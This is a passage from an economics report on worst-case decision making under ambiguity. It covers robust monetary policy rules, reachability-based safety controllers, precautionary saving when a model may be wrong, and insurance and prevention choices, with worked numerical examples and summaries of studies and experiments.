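Giannoni estimated the trade-off with figures for the United States. With the response to output held fixed, the worst-case rule raises the interest rate's response to each point of inflation from 2.22 to 8.29. This reduces the worst-case loss by 0.28, from 3.30 to 3.02, but increases the loss if the baseline model is right by 0.18, from 2.28 to 2.46. Interest rates would swing less than the jump to 8.29 suggests. Under the baseline model, their measured variability rises by about 40 percent, because the stronger rule keeps inflation so near its target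 that there is less of it to respond to. Giannoni also proved that the worst-case policymaker moves its rate closer to one-for-one with the natural rate, but never beyond that.

### Economies that drift when left alone

Onatski and Stock used a model of the US economy in which inflation does not return to target by itself. The ordinary rule had a coefficient of 2.71 on inflation and 1.58 on the output gap. A worst-case rule that guarded against both bad shocks and a faulty model had coefficients of 6.42 and 2.75. Onatski and Stock explain that the most dangerous economy is an unstable one in which monetary policy has almost no effect, so only a forceful rule can stabilize it.

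Suppose a deviation from target grows by 20 percent each period if nobody intervenes. The policymaker responds with $g$ times the deviation, and each unit of response removes $b$, so next period's deviation is $1.2 - bg$ times this period's. If $b$ might be as low as 0.5, $g$ must exceed 0.4 to guarantee that the deviation shrinks. If $b$ might be as low as 0.1, $g$ must exceed 2. If $b$ might also be as high as 1, $g$ must stay below 2.2, because a stronger response could overshoot by more each time. If $b$ might lie anywhere from 0.09 to 1, no fixed $g$ guarantees stability.

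Doing nothing here leads to losses that grow without limit, whereas Brainard's policymaker can always keep its loss to 1 by doing nothing. An expected-loss policymaker that cares equally about all future periods would therefore have to act as strongly as a worst-case one. Even if it gave $b=0.1$ a probability of only 1 percent, it would need $g$ above 2, since 1 percent of an unlimited loss is still unlimited.

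Measurement error did little to weaken the response to inflation in Onatski and Stock's worst-case rule. When they added moderate errors to inflation and the output gap, the response stayed between 5.84 and 6.23. It fell as low as 4.61 only when the errors were larger than the economy's own shocks.

### Narrower doubts and weaker rules

Worst-case rules can also be weaker, depending on what the policymaker doubts. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen estimated a forward-looking model of the US economy, in which people act on what they expect to happen. They compared a policymaker that fears its model may be wrong in some way it cannot specify with policymakers that fear errors in particular coefficients or in how long effects take to appear.

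In one study of a central bank that cares mainly about output, the ordinary optimal rule eventually raises the interest rate by 6.6 points for each point of inflation. Unspecified doubt about the model raised that to 8.0 or 8.8, depending on how the researchers measured losses. Doubt about particular parts of the model lowered it to between 1.1 and 3.2, close to the 2.6 they estimated from the Federal Reserve's behaviour. They concluded that "the denser the fog of Knightian uncertainty, the greater the tendency for decisive action". Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is what this report calls ambiguity. Onatski and Stock found a similar pattern, in that their rules became less aggressive as they defined the possible errors more narrowly.

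The two groups of rules are hard to compare because they have different objectives. The stronger rules minimise a worst-case loss. The weaker ones maximise the size of the error that the economy can absorb without becoming unstable, regardless of how well it performs short of that point, so they can do badly. If the baseline model is right, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's ordinary rule produces a loss of 3.8, while the rules for specific doubts produce losses from 4.8 to 17.3. The rule with the highest loss even cuts interest rates when output is above normal. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the change of objective, but the results do not show how much.

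Forward-looking behaviour alone also does not determine whether worst-case policy acts harder, since Giannoni's model has it too. Leitemo and Söderström's *Robust Monetary Policy in the New Keynesian Framework* (2008) solves a small forward-looking model exactly. In all cases but one, more concern for robustness strengthens the response to cost shocks, such as a jump in wages, and leaves the response to demand shocks unchanged. Their *Robust Monetary Policy in a Small Open Economy* adds an exchange rate and lets the central bank doubt different equations separately. Policy then becomes stronger or weaker depending on the shock and on which equation the bank distrusts.

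Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) tested several robust rules in a setting based on the rise and fall of US inflation after the 1960s, where the policymaker kept re-estimating its model. Robust policy helped only when it was carefully tailored to the problem. The rule that assumed the least about how the model might be wrong was too strong.

### Safety controllers that wait until the edge

Some engineers use worst-case reasoning to build a controller that leaves a machine alone almost all the time and then intervenes with full force. The method, reachability analysis, begins with a set of failures to avoid, such as hitting a wall, and a limit on how large outside disturbances can be. For every state $s$ of the machine, it calculates the closest the machine would come to failure if the controller did its best and nature did its worst:

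$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{d}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller's strategy, $d$ is the disturbance, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$, with negative values after a failure. The safe region is the set of states where $V(s) \geq 0$, from which the controller can guarantee safety.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and wind or slope can change that by at most 1 in either direction. In the worst case the car slows by only 4, and it needs 50 metres to stop. At 51 metres the safety controller does nothing, and a human driver or an untested program can drive freely. At 50 metres the controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can, because anything less could end in a crash.

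The safety controller does nothing for so long because the engineers require only that its worst case be good enough, whereas a maximin agent seeks the best worst case available. A controller that maximised its guaranteed distance from the wall would start braking at once, even half a kilometre away. The safety controller can wait because it relies on its own ability to stop the car later.

Greater pessimism makes the controller intervene sooner. If the wind could change the car's deceleration by 3 instead of 1, it would have to take over 100 metres from the wall. Doubt about the brakes also makes the controller act sooner, whereas doubt about the effects of policy made Brainard's policymaker do less. If the brakes might provide as little as 2 while the wind stays within 1, the controller has to take over at 200 metres, because doing nothing near a wall is not safe.

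Full braking can also be more than the situation needs. When the wind is calm, hard braking returns the car to the safe region almost at once, and the driver regains control and may speed up again. To avoid rapid switching between driver and controller, engineers often limit the driver's choices gradually as the car nears the edge of the safe region. They also have to keep the assumed disturbances reasonable. If the wind could entirely cancel the weakest possible brakes, no distance would be safe for a moving car, and a controller built to brake whenever it cannot guarantee safety would take over from the start.

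## Saving more because the model may be wrong

A worker who worries about her future income usually has little influence over it, but she can save. Economists call this precautionary saving when she knows the odds she faces. If she suspects she has the odds wrong, worst-case planning gives her another reason to save, which applies even when the precautionary reason does not.

### Saving against known odds

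Suppose a worker earns 100 this year and will earn either 50 or 150 next year, with equal probability. She cares equally about both years, and savings pay no interest. Her expected income next year is also 100, and if she were certain to earn that amount, she would save nothing.

Whether the risk makes her save depends on her marginal utility, the value to her of spending one more unit. She saves the amount $s$ that makes marginal utility this year equal to its expected value next year. If her utility is the logarithm of her spending, marginal utility is one divided by spending, so

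$$\frac{1}{100-s} = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{50+s}+\frac{1}{150+s}\right),$$

and she saves about 11.2. Marginal utility climbs steeply when spending is low, so an extra unit gains more value in a bad year than it loses in a good one. Economists call such marginal utility convex.

Suppose her utility is quadratic, $-(b-c)^2$, where $c$ is her spending and $b$ is a high level of spending at which she would want nothing more. Marginal utility is then linear in $c$, so the effects of the bad year and the good year on expected marginal utility cancel out, and she saves nothing. She still dislikes the risk, but saving doesn't reduce it.

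### Saving against a wrong forecast

Suppose the worker still has quadratic utility but can't rule out that her average pay next year will be as low as 80 or as high as 120, with the same swing of 50 either way. However much she saves, her worst case is an average of 80. She therefore sets this year's spending, $100-s$, equal to next year's average spending in that case, $80+s$, and saves 10. An expected-value worker who considers 80 and 120 equally likely saves nothing, so the whole 10 comes from pessimism. If the original forecast of 100 was right, the pessimist spends 90 this year and an average of 110 next year.

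*Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) built this motive into a model of lifetime saving. Nature plays the role of the "malignant being" that tries to deceive Descartes in the paper's epigraph. The model uses the penalty version of worst-case planning, which penalizes nature for departing from the baseline model.

QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* works through the model with a consumer whose income has a permanent part and a passing part. She discounts each period by a factor $\beta$ and can borrow or lend at a gross interest rate $R = 1/\beta$, so interest exactly offsets her impatience. Each period has three steps:

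1. The consumer sees her assets and income and chooses how much to spend.
2. Nature shifts the average of next period's income shock by $v$, at a price of $\theta v^2$.
3. Chance draws the shock around the shifted average, which gives the consumer her new income and assets.

If $x$ stands for her assets and income, the value of her position satisfies

$$V(x) = \max_{c}\ \min_{v}\ \Big[-(b-c)^2 + \beta\big(\theta v^2 + \mathbb{E}\,V(x')\big)\Big],$$

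where $x'$ is her position next period.

How far nature shifts income depends on the consumer's shortfall, $m = b - c$. Losing a unit hurts her more when the shortfall is large, so nature's best shift is proportional to it. Under the baseline model, a consumer who trusts that model has a shortfall that drifts up and down at random, with no tendency to grow. For a doubting consumer who spends in the same way, the worst-case model is

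$$m_{t+1} = \zeta\, m_t + \alpha\, w_{t+1}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Here $w$ is an ordinary random shock and $\alpha^2$ is the variance of the resulting change in spending. A $\zeta$ above 1 means the doubting consumer plans as if her shortfall will keep growing.

The worst case consists mostly of slow, lasting declines in income because the consumer can already cope with brief ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, she absorbs a one-off loss of 1 by spending 0.05 less in every period, whereas a permanent income cut of 1 lowers her spending by the full 1. In QuantEcon's example, temporary shocks are twice as large as permanent ones, yet permanent shocks account for 99 percent of $\alpha^2$. Sargent's central bank, which also planned for the worst case, feared lasting shocks too.

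### Doubt and patience

Hansen and his co-authors proved that a doubting consumer can save exactly as much as a trusting one if the two differ in patience. Write $\sigma = -1/\theta$, so that $\sigma$ is zero for a consumer with no doubts and more negative for one with stronger doubts. Start from a trusting consumer with discount factor $\beta = 1/R$. A doubting consumer makes the same choices if her discount factor is

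$$\hat\beta = \beta + \frac{\sigma\alpha^2\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

This discount factor is lower than $\beta$ because $\sigma$ is negative. In QuantEcon's example, $\beta$ is 0.95 and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.0227. With $\sigma = -0.05$, the doubting consumer needs a discount factor of about 0.928. The worst-case persistence $\zeta$ equals $\beta/\hat\beta$, or 1.023, so in the worst-case model she plans for, her shortfall roughly doubles in 30 periods.

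Doubt makes the consumer save more, just as extra patience would. She therefore has to be less patient than a trusting consumer for the two to save the same amount. This does not mean that doubt makes people impatient. If the doubting consumer's discount factor is $1/R$, a trusting consumer has to be more patient than she is to save as much.

After a loss, a consumer who doubts her model initially cuts spending more than one who trusts it. Suppose two consumers both have a discount factor of 0.95 and unexpectedly lose 100. The trusting one spends 5 less in that period and every later one. The other, in the same model but with $\sigma = -0.05$, spends 8.8 less at first, and her spending then gradually recovers if the baseline model is right. Luo and Young (2016) likewise found that a consumer with such doubts cuts spending more after a loss than an ordinary precautionary saver does.

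An observer therefore can't infer pessimism from large savings. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* describes a population whose members have different doubts and different discount factors but save identically. Their beliefs about future income still differ, and doubt and patience affect asset prices differently.

### Limits on doubt

The model has a solution only if the consumer's doubts are not too strong. The limit, or breakdown point, is

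$$\underline{\sigma} = -\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{\alpha^2},$$

which is about −0.110 in QuantEcon's example. Beyond it, nature can cause losses that grow faster than the penalty and discounting can contain. Every plan then has an infinitely bad worst case.

Saving becomes drastic as doubt nears this limit. At $\sigma = -0.10$, the consumer with a discount factor of 0.95 cuts her spending by 37 at once after the loss of 100, and just short of $-0.110$ she cuts it by almost the full 100. More volatile income and greater patience both bring the limit closer to zero. QuantEcon's discount factor is only illustrative. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini estimated a factor of 0.997 per quarter from US data for 1970 to 1996.

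Another way to limit doubt is to consider only worst-case models that are hard to distinguish statistically from the baseline. Suppose a statistician receives data generated by one of the two models and picks whichever fits better. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one, averaged over the two cases. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart. Hansen and his co-authors suggested that a doubt is plausible if this probability is above 0.2. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) used the same measure to limit doubt in an economy where people cannot observe everything that affects their income.

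For $\sigma = -0.066$, which is 60 percent of the way to breakdown, QuantEcon calculated the following probabilities:

| Quarterly data available | Detection error probability |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.41 |
| 10 years | 0.33 |
| 20 years | 0.15 |
| 40 years | 0.02 |

With ten years of data, the probability stays above 0.2 almost all the way to breakdown, so the data rule out hardly any doubt that the model can represent. Forty years of data easily rule out this particular doubt. A consumer who applied the test would therefore save less as her records grew longer. But the threshold of 0.2 is a convention, and old records are little help in judging a threat that has only just appeared. For example, a weaver with forty years of steady earnings can still reasonably worry about the first power loom in town.

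### When everyone wants to save

Luo, Nie and Young (2015), in *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality*, studied an economy in which all consumers doubt their forecasts of their own income. In their model, precautionary saving per year is

$$\Gamma = \tfrac12\, r\left(\gamma + \frac{\vartheta}{\psi}\right)\sigma_s^2.$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate, $\gamma$ is risk aversion, $\vartheta$ is the strength of doubt, $\psi$ is the consumer's willingness to shift spending over time, and $\sigma_s^2$ measures how uncertain her lifetime resources are. Doubt therefore affects saving in the same way as extra risk aversion. With $\gamma = 4.5$, $\vartheta = 5$ and $\psi = 0.5$, a consumer saves as if her risk aversion were 14.5.

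Luo and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of income from a long-running survey of American households. With $\gamma = 3$, $\psi = 0.5$ and no doubt about the model, the equilibrium interest rate is 2.92 percent and the formula gives precautionary saving of about 12 percent of average income. If $\vartheta$, the measure of doubt, rose to 5 and the interest rate stayed the same, precautionary saving would rise to about 50 percent of average income.

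But the only asset in this version of the model is a loan from one consumer to another, so consumers can't all add to their savings at once. The interest rate falls to 1.98 percent instead, and at that rate their wish to spend early cancels their wish to save. A pessimist can build up a large reserve only if somebody else will borrow from her or sell assets to her, or if she can store real goods.

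Luo and colleagues also estimated how much a typical consumer would give up to eliminate model uncertainty. They added a risky asset to the model, set $\gamma$ to 4.5 and chose $\vartheta = 2.9$ to match American data, which gives a detection error probability of 0.19. The consumer would give up 15.1 percent of her initial wealth, including the present value of her future pay. Raising $\vartheta$ by half increased this share to 19 percent. An earlier version, *Robust Permanent Income in General Equilibrium*, put the cost at up to 10 percent of permanent income, the steady income that a person's total resources could support.

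The 15 percent figure compares an economy with doubt to one without, and interest rates differ between the two, so it doesn't measure what one consumer would pay an adviser to settle her own doubts. Another calculation is more relevant to control-seeking. Cutting the variance of household income by 10 percent would be worth as much to a doubting consumer as a 16.9 percent rise in her initial income, compared with 7.4 percent for a consumer who has no doubt. Doubt therefore more than doubles what she would pay for a steadier income, though she may have no way to make it steadier.

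### Doubts about the savings themselves

All these consumers trust the place where they keep their money, or at least where they keep the safe part of it. An investor who doubts what her investments will earn sees saving differently, much as the farmer who feared a leak saw storing water differently.

*The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor* (Biagini and Pınar, 2015) shows how an investor would divide her wealth between a safe asset and risky ones if she planned for the worst average return she can't rule out. Suppose she expects shares to earn 6 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and her risk aversion is 2. If she trusts these figures, she puts 75 percent of her wealth in shares. If she can't rule out an advantage of only 4 points, she puts in 50 percent, and if she can't rule out zero, she buys none.

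Her total saving may rise or fall. Lower returns make her poorer over her lifetime, which is a reason to spend less now, but they also reduce the reward for saving. Biagini and Pınar showed that the first effect is larger if her risk aversion is above 1 and smaller if it is below 1. Suppose the safe asset pays 2 percent and she discounts the future at 6 percent a year. With risk aversion of 2, losing all confidence in shares lowers her spending from 5.1 to 4 percent of her wealth per year. With risk aversion of one half, it raises her spending from 1 to 10 percent, so she runs down her wealth.

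Avoiding the risky asset can also be dangerous. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2014) studies an investor who spends a fixed amount each year and wants to avoid running out of money before she dies. She knows how volatile shares are but doubts their average return. In the extreme case, the model lets that return be arbitrarily bad without penalty, and she doesn't invest in shares at all.

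A retiree with wealth of 25 spends 1 a year, earns 2 percent on bank deposits and expects to live another 25 years. She counts herself ruined if her wealth falls to 1. She would need 50 to live on the interest forever. With 25 in the bank, her money lasts about 34 years, and she has a 26 percent chance of living longer than that. If she trusted an estimate that shares have an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent, she would put about 10 of her 25 into shares, and her chance of ruin would be about 0.1 percent. If she planned for the worst case instead, she would keep everything in the bank and accept the 26 percent chance of ruin, because that chance is the same under every model of the stock market.

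This passivity depends on the investor being mortal. If she lived forever, keeping everything in the bank would certainly ruin her. Bayraktar and Zhang found that she would invest the same amount however much she doubted the returns, provided there was still some penalty on worst-case returns for departing from her estimate. In the example, she would put 12.5 into shares, more than a mortal investor with no doubts would. Doing nothing was also unsafe for the central bank that Onatski and Stock studied.

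### Who ends up with the wealth

Pessimists save more in some of these models, but they also give up profitable investments. Whether they end up richer than others depends on which effect is larger. *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015) compares two groups in a market that runs forever. One group maximises expected utility with correct beliefs, and the other is averse to ambiguity as in Klibanoff and colleagues' smooth model, which applies a concave function $\varphi$ to the expected value under each candidate model. A group survives if its share of consumption doesn't shrink to nothing.

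Ambiguity-averse consumers survive if the ambiguity fades with time or if the economy's total output carries no risk. In both cases they are fully insured against ambiguity and, as Guerdjikova and Sciubba explain, behave like everyone else, so they have no lasting effect on prices. Without full insurance, they act as if their discount factor had changed and as if their beliefs were wrong, which loses them money. If doubt makes them act more patiently, the extra saving can make up for these losses.

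With large, persistent ambiguity and risky total output, the winner depends on the shape of $\varphi$. Ambiguity-averse consumers survive and drive out the expected-utility maximisers if they become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off and if

$$-\frac{\varphi'''}{\varphi''} \;>\; 2\left(-\frac{\varphi''}{\varphi'}\right).$$

The left side, called ambiguity prudence, measures how strongly ambiguity makes agents save, and the bracket on the right measures how much they dislike it. If their aversion to ambiguity stays constant or rises as they become better off, they survive only when total output carries no risk.

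A square-root $\varphi$ satisfies the inequality, but a logarithm gives equality and more sharply curved power functions violate it. The theorem therefore holds for people with a mild aversion to ambiguity, and gives no reason to expect maximin savers, at the far extreme, to take over a market. An earlier version by Guerdjikova and Sciubba had the weaker result that consumers with constant relative ambiguity aversion survive with positive probability.

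Wealth can also change how much doubt matters. In Kasa and Lei's (2017) *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality*, people can invest in a private business but doubt its average return. A wealthy investor has more at stake, which makes her worry more, but each unit she loses matters less to her. If risk aversion is above 1, the second effect is stronger and her doubts fade as she grows richer. She then invests a larger share of her wealth in the business than a poorer investor does and earns more on average, which widens the gap between them.

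Kasa and Lei start with an economy in which people have no doubts about their model. The richest 1 percent own 24.3 percent of all wealth, close to the American figure around 1980. Adding a modest amount of doubt raises their long-run share to 36.9 percent. The actual American share reached about 42 percent in 2012. Most of the change takes about 60 years in this economy, whereas the real increase took 35 to 40. Kasa and Lei conclude that a plausible rise in uncertainty could explain about half of the increase.

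The result depends on how the modeller sets nature's penalty. Kasa and Lei keep it fixed, so doubt affects people's choices less as they grow richer. Luo and colleagues adjust it so that doubt matters equally at every level of wealth, however much their consumers save. If Kasa and Lei are right, a pessimist who saves enough will start to take risks that she once avoided.

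## Insurance, loss reduction and prevention under ambiguity

Savings help with almost any misfortune. People also spend money to guard against particular dangers, either by making a loss smaller (self-insurance) or by making it less likely (self-protection, also called prevention). Pessimism can increase one kind of spending while reducing the other.

The woman from the earlier example owns a grain mill below somebody else's dam. If the dam fails, she loses 100. Her best guess is that the chance of failure this year is 20 percent, but she can't rule out anything from 15 to 40 percent. She is risk-neutral, so she cares only about her expected losses, and she is considering two measures that cost 5 each.

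She could move some grain upstairs, which would save 20 if the mill flooded. With a 20 percent chance of a flood, the expected saving is 4, so an expected-value miller leaves the grain where it is. A maximin miller plans for a 40 percent chance, which raises the expected saving to 8, so she moves it.

She could also pay 5 to repair the dam, which would lower the chance of failure by between 1 and 15 percentage points. If every figure in that range is equally likely, the average reduction is 8 points, which is worth 8, so the expected-value miller pays for the repairs. In the maximin miller's worst case, the dam has a 40 percent chance of failing and the repairs lower it by only one point. Her expected loss would then be 39, plus 5 for the repairs, compared with 40 if she did nothing. The maximin miller therefore moves her grain and leaves the dam alone, while the expected-value miller does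 the opposite.

This result depends on repairs being least effective when the dam is in its worst condition. Suppose instead that they help most then, removing 15 points from a 40 percent chance of failure but only 1 point from a 15 percent chance, with the reduction rising evenly in between. The maximin miller's worst case with repairs is now a loss of 25 plus the cost of 5, or 30 in total. Her worst case without them is 40, so she pays for the repairs. She can ignore the possibility that they remove only 1 point, because that happens only if the dam is fairly safe. The expected-value miller, going by her best guess of 20 percent, expects the repairs to remove just under 4 points. That is worth less than their cost of 5, so she refuses.

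Doubts about the upper floor can reverse the other choice. If that floor might flood too, moving the grain could save as little as 2. The move is then worth only 0.8 in the worst case, so the pessimist leaves her grain downstairs.

### Why a risk-averse pessimist may prevent less

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion can discourage prevention even when everyone knows how well it works. They used Klibanoff and colleagues' smooth model, in which a concave function $\varphi$ makes bad models count for more. An ambiguity-averse person then values a small measure as an expected-utility maximiser would if she replaced the average probability of loss with

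$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_\nu \mu(\nu)\,\varphi'(V_\nu)\,p_\nu}{\sum_\nu \mu(\nu)\,\varphi'(V_\nu)}.$$

Here $p_\nu$ is the probability of loss under model $\nu$, $V_\nu$ is her expected utility under that model, and $\mu(\nu)$ is the probability she gives the model. Models with a high probability of loss have a low $V_\nu$, where $\varphi$ is steepest, so they get extra weight and $\hat p$ is above the average. For a maximin agent, $\hat p$ is the highest probability of loss in the set.

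Suppose she has wealth $W$ and may lose $L$. For each extra unit of money that she would receive after a loss, she would pay up to

$$\frac{\hat p\,u'(W-L)}{\hat p\,u'(W-L)+(1-\hat p)\,u'(W)}.$$

A higher $\hat p$ makes this larger, because she thinks it more likely that she will need the money. For a small reduction in the probability of loss, she would pay, per unit of probability,

$$\frac{u(W)-u(W-L)}{\hat p\,u'(W-L)+(1-\hat p)\,u'(W)}.$$

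The numerator is the utility she gains by avoiding the loss, which does not depend on how likely the loss was. The denominator is the utility she expects to give up by paying one unit of money. She pays whether or not the loss happens, and paying reduces her utility more if it does. A pessimist thinks the loss is more likely, so she expects to give up more utility for each unit she pays and will pay less for the same measure.

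If she were not averse to risk, a unit of money would matter equally to her in every case, so pessimism would not change the value of a known reduction. Repairs certain to remove 8 points would be worth 8 to both millers.

Now suppose the miller is averse to risk. She has wealth of 150, her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and a dam failure would still cost her 100. The table shows the most she would pay for four measures.

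| Measure | Expected-value miller (20 percent) | Maximin miller (40 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| One extra unit of money after a loss | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| One percentage point off the chance of loss | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| One twentieth off the chance of loss | 1.19 | 1.85 |
| No chance of loss at all | 29.6 | 53.3 |

The first two rows illustrate the result of Alary and colleagues. It requires several conditions:

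- The person's doubts concern the probability of one outcome, and she knows the relative chances of all the others.
- That outcome is bad compared with the others.
- Prevention lowers its probability by the same amount under every model, or by less under the more dangerous ones.
- The cost comes out of the same wealth that the loss would reduce.

The second condition always holds when the only outcomes are a loss and no loss, but it can fail when there are more. Suppose, for example, that a farmer is unsure how likely hail is. Hail would leave her with 80. Without hail, she is equally likely to have 100 or, if locusts come, 10. With logarithmic utility, she values the gamble without hail the same as a certain 32, so hail is comparatively good news. A pessimist therefore gives hail less weight and buys less insurance against it.

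For prevention, Alary and colleagues also assume that people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer. Even then, ambiguity aversion can increase prevention if the outcome with the uncertain probability is only moderately bad and another possible outcome is much worse. People who fear the moderately bad outcome then see extreme poverty as less likely, so they are less reluctant to spend money on prevention.

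### When prevention rises too

*Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (Snow, 2011) found that ambiguity aversion raises spending on both loss reduction and prevention. Snow's model has two outcomes and assumes that prevention lowers the probability of loss by the same proportion, whatever that probability is. For example, a measure that cuts the probability by a twentieth lowers a 20 percent chance by one percentage point and a 40 percent chance by two. In the third row of the table, the benefit of the extra point outweighs the greater burden of paying, so the pessimist pays more.

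Snow's result holds at the level of prevention that an expected-utility maximiser would choose, where the last unit of spending reduces her expected loss of utility by just enough to justify its cost. Under a model with twice the danger, that unit reduces the expected loss by twice as much. A pessimist gives such models more weight, so she spends beyond that level.

Whether Snow's assumption is realistic depends on what the miller doubts. Suppose she can repair a crack whose danger she understands, but she is unsure how likely earthquakes are. The repair lowers the probability of loss by the same number of percentage points however likely earthquakes are, so the result of Alary and colleagues applies. A channel that diverts half of all floods, whatever their cause, fits Snow's assumption. Pessimism therefore encourages her to reduce the danger she is unsure about, and discourages her from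 dealing with familiar dangers while the unfamiliar one remains.

The last row of the table covers a more drastic step, removing the danger completely. A maximin miller pays almost twice as much for this as an expected-value miller, but pays less for one point off the chance of loss. Alary and colleagues proved a related result that holds whatever the person is unsure about. Ambiguity aversion always raises the amount she would pay to exchange her uncertain wealth for its average, because the exchange removes the ambiguity along with the risk.

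Timing matters too. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of a young person who can exercise now to avoid a heart attack in old age. The effort comes decades before the possible loss. With $e$ for spending on prevention and $V_\nu(e)$ for next period's expected utility under model $\nu$, the person maximises

$$u(w_1-e)+\varphi^{-1}\Big(\sum_\nu \mu(\nu)\,\varphi\big(V_\nu(e)\big)\Big).$$

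Ambiguity affects only the second term. A pessimist still thinks the loss is more likely, but she pays the cost out of this period's wealth $w_1$, which she already knows, so her pessimism does not increase the utility she loses by paying.

Berger shows that if prevention lowers the probability of loss by the same number of percentage points under every model, a maximin agent spends exactly as much on it as an expected-utility maximiser. An agent whose aversion to ambiguity falls as her prospects improve spends more, because prevention also makes the remaining ambiguity bother her less. If prevention lowers the probability more under the more dangerous models, which Berger considers natural in many situations, a maximin agent also spends more than an expected-utility maximiser. If it lowers the probability less under those models, she may spend more or less.

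Berger's consumer cannot save, which affects the comparison. Suppose the miller earns 150 this year and will have 150 next year, or 50 if the dam fails. Without savings, the expected-value miller and the maximin miller would each pay about 1.64 today to cut the chance of failure by one percentage point. If they can save at no interest, the expected-value miller saves 19 and the maximin miller saves 30. For a small reduction in the chance of failure, the expected-value miller would then pay about 1.17 per point and the maximin miller about 0.97. The maximin miller would pay less because she has less left to spend today and because her larger reserve would soften the loss, so she gains less by preventing it. Her reserve partly replaces prevention, as in the one-period model.

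### Which losses a pessimist insures

Like self-insurance, insurance bought from a company leaves the customer with more money after a loss. Alary and colleagues found that when only one loss is possible, ambiguity aversion always increases the share of it that a customer insures. They note that this may not hold when the ambiguity extends to several outcomes.

Ambiguity can also change the form of the best policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, if the premium depends only on the insurer's expected payments, an expected-utility customer does best with a straight deductible, where she bears losses up to a fixed amount and the insurer pays the rest. Alary and colleagues proved that a straight deductible is still best, but should be smaller, for an ambiguity-averse customer who is unsure how likely a loss is but knows how large it is likely to be.

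The result changes if she is unsure how likely a large loss is. In their example, a customer has wealth of 3 and may lose 0, 1 or 2. Under one model, she is equally likely to lose 0 or 1 and never loses 2. Under the other, she loses 2 half the time, and 0 or 1 a quarter of the time each. If the two models are equally likely, the best policy for a strongly ambiguity-averse customer pays 0.41 after the small loss and 1.63 after the large one. She insures the large loss so heavily that, before subtracting the premium, she has more wealth after it (2.63) than after the small one (2.41).

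*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, a 2011 article on insurers' decisions in the United States, found that insurers charge higher premiums when the probability of a loss is ambiguous. A pessimist may therefore find insurance most expensive where she most wants it, which gives her another reason to protect herself with her own reserves.

### Experiments on insurance and precaution

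In *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996) studied how ambiguity affects the value people place on self-insurance and self-protection. The laboratory experiment in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle, 2015) produced the pattern that Alary and colleagues predicted. Participants were more likely to buy insurance after an ambiguous increase in the probability of loss. When they couldn't buy insurance, they invested less in precaution if the probability was ambiguous than if they knew it.

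The finding on precaution is the clearer of the two, because an ambiguous increase in probability raises both the ambiguity and the danger. Bajtelsmit and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may explain why people buy so much liability insurance instead of taking enough care to avoid causing harm.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities of loss. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, whether or not they knew the exact probability. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more. Participants' level of worry predicted their offers much better than their estimates of the probability of loss did. The effect of ambiguity supports the prediction that it increases demand for insurance, but the finding about worry suggests that people weren't simply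 planning for a higher probability.

### Insurance that may not pay

An insurer may go bankrupt, dispute a claim or point to an exclusion in the contract. The customer then loses both her property and her premium, so her worst outcome is worse than if she had bought no insurance.

Suppose the risk-neutral miller can insure her whole loss of 100 for 25. If she maximizes expected value, she expects to lose 20, so she doesn't buy the policy. If she follows maximin, she plans for an expected loss of 40 and buys the policy if she is sure the insurer will pay. But if the insurer might reject half of all valid claims, her worst-case expected loss with the policy is 20 plus the premium, or 45, compared with 40 without it, so she doesn't buy. She stops buying once she can't rule out a rejection rate above 37.5 percent.

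Full cover from an unreliable insurer works like prevention, since it lowers the chance of an uncompensated loss without reducing its size. Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, compared a consumer who knows how often her insurer fails to pay with one who is unsure but whose average estimate is the same. If both are averse to risk and ambiguity, the unsure consumer buys less insurance.

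In some of the unsure consumer's models, the insurer is more reliable than average, and in others it is less reliable. A more reliable insurer is a reason to buy more insurance, but she gives those models less weight because she is ambiguity averse. With a less reliable insurer, she is less likely to receive a payment and more likely to be paying premiums she can't afford to lose. Peter and Ying found the same effect in other models of ambiguity aversion, so it doesn't depend on the smooth model.

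In *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, Biener, Landmann and Santana tested the effect in 2013 with 816 people in 42 Philippine villages. In each of six rounds, participants started with 210 pesos, close to the local minimum daily wage for farm work, and had a 30 percent chance of losing 150. They could insure the whole loss before drawing a ball from a bag to see whether they had lost the money. Anyone who made a claim then drew from a second bag to see whether the insurer would pay.

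| Chance that the insurer fails to pay | Premium in pesos | Share who bought insurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 87.9 percent |
| 10 percent, known | 50 | 70.7 percent |
| Unknown, 10 percent on average | 50 | 56.3 percent |

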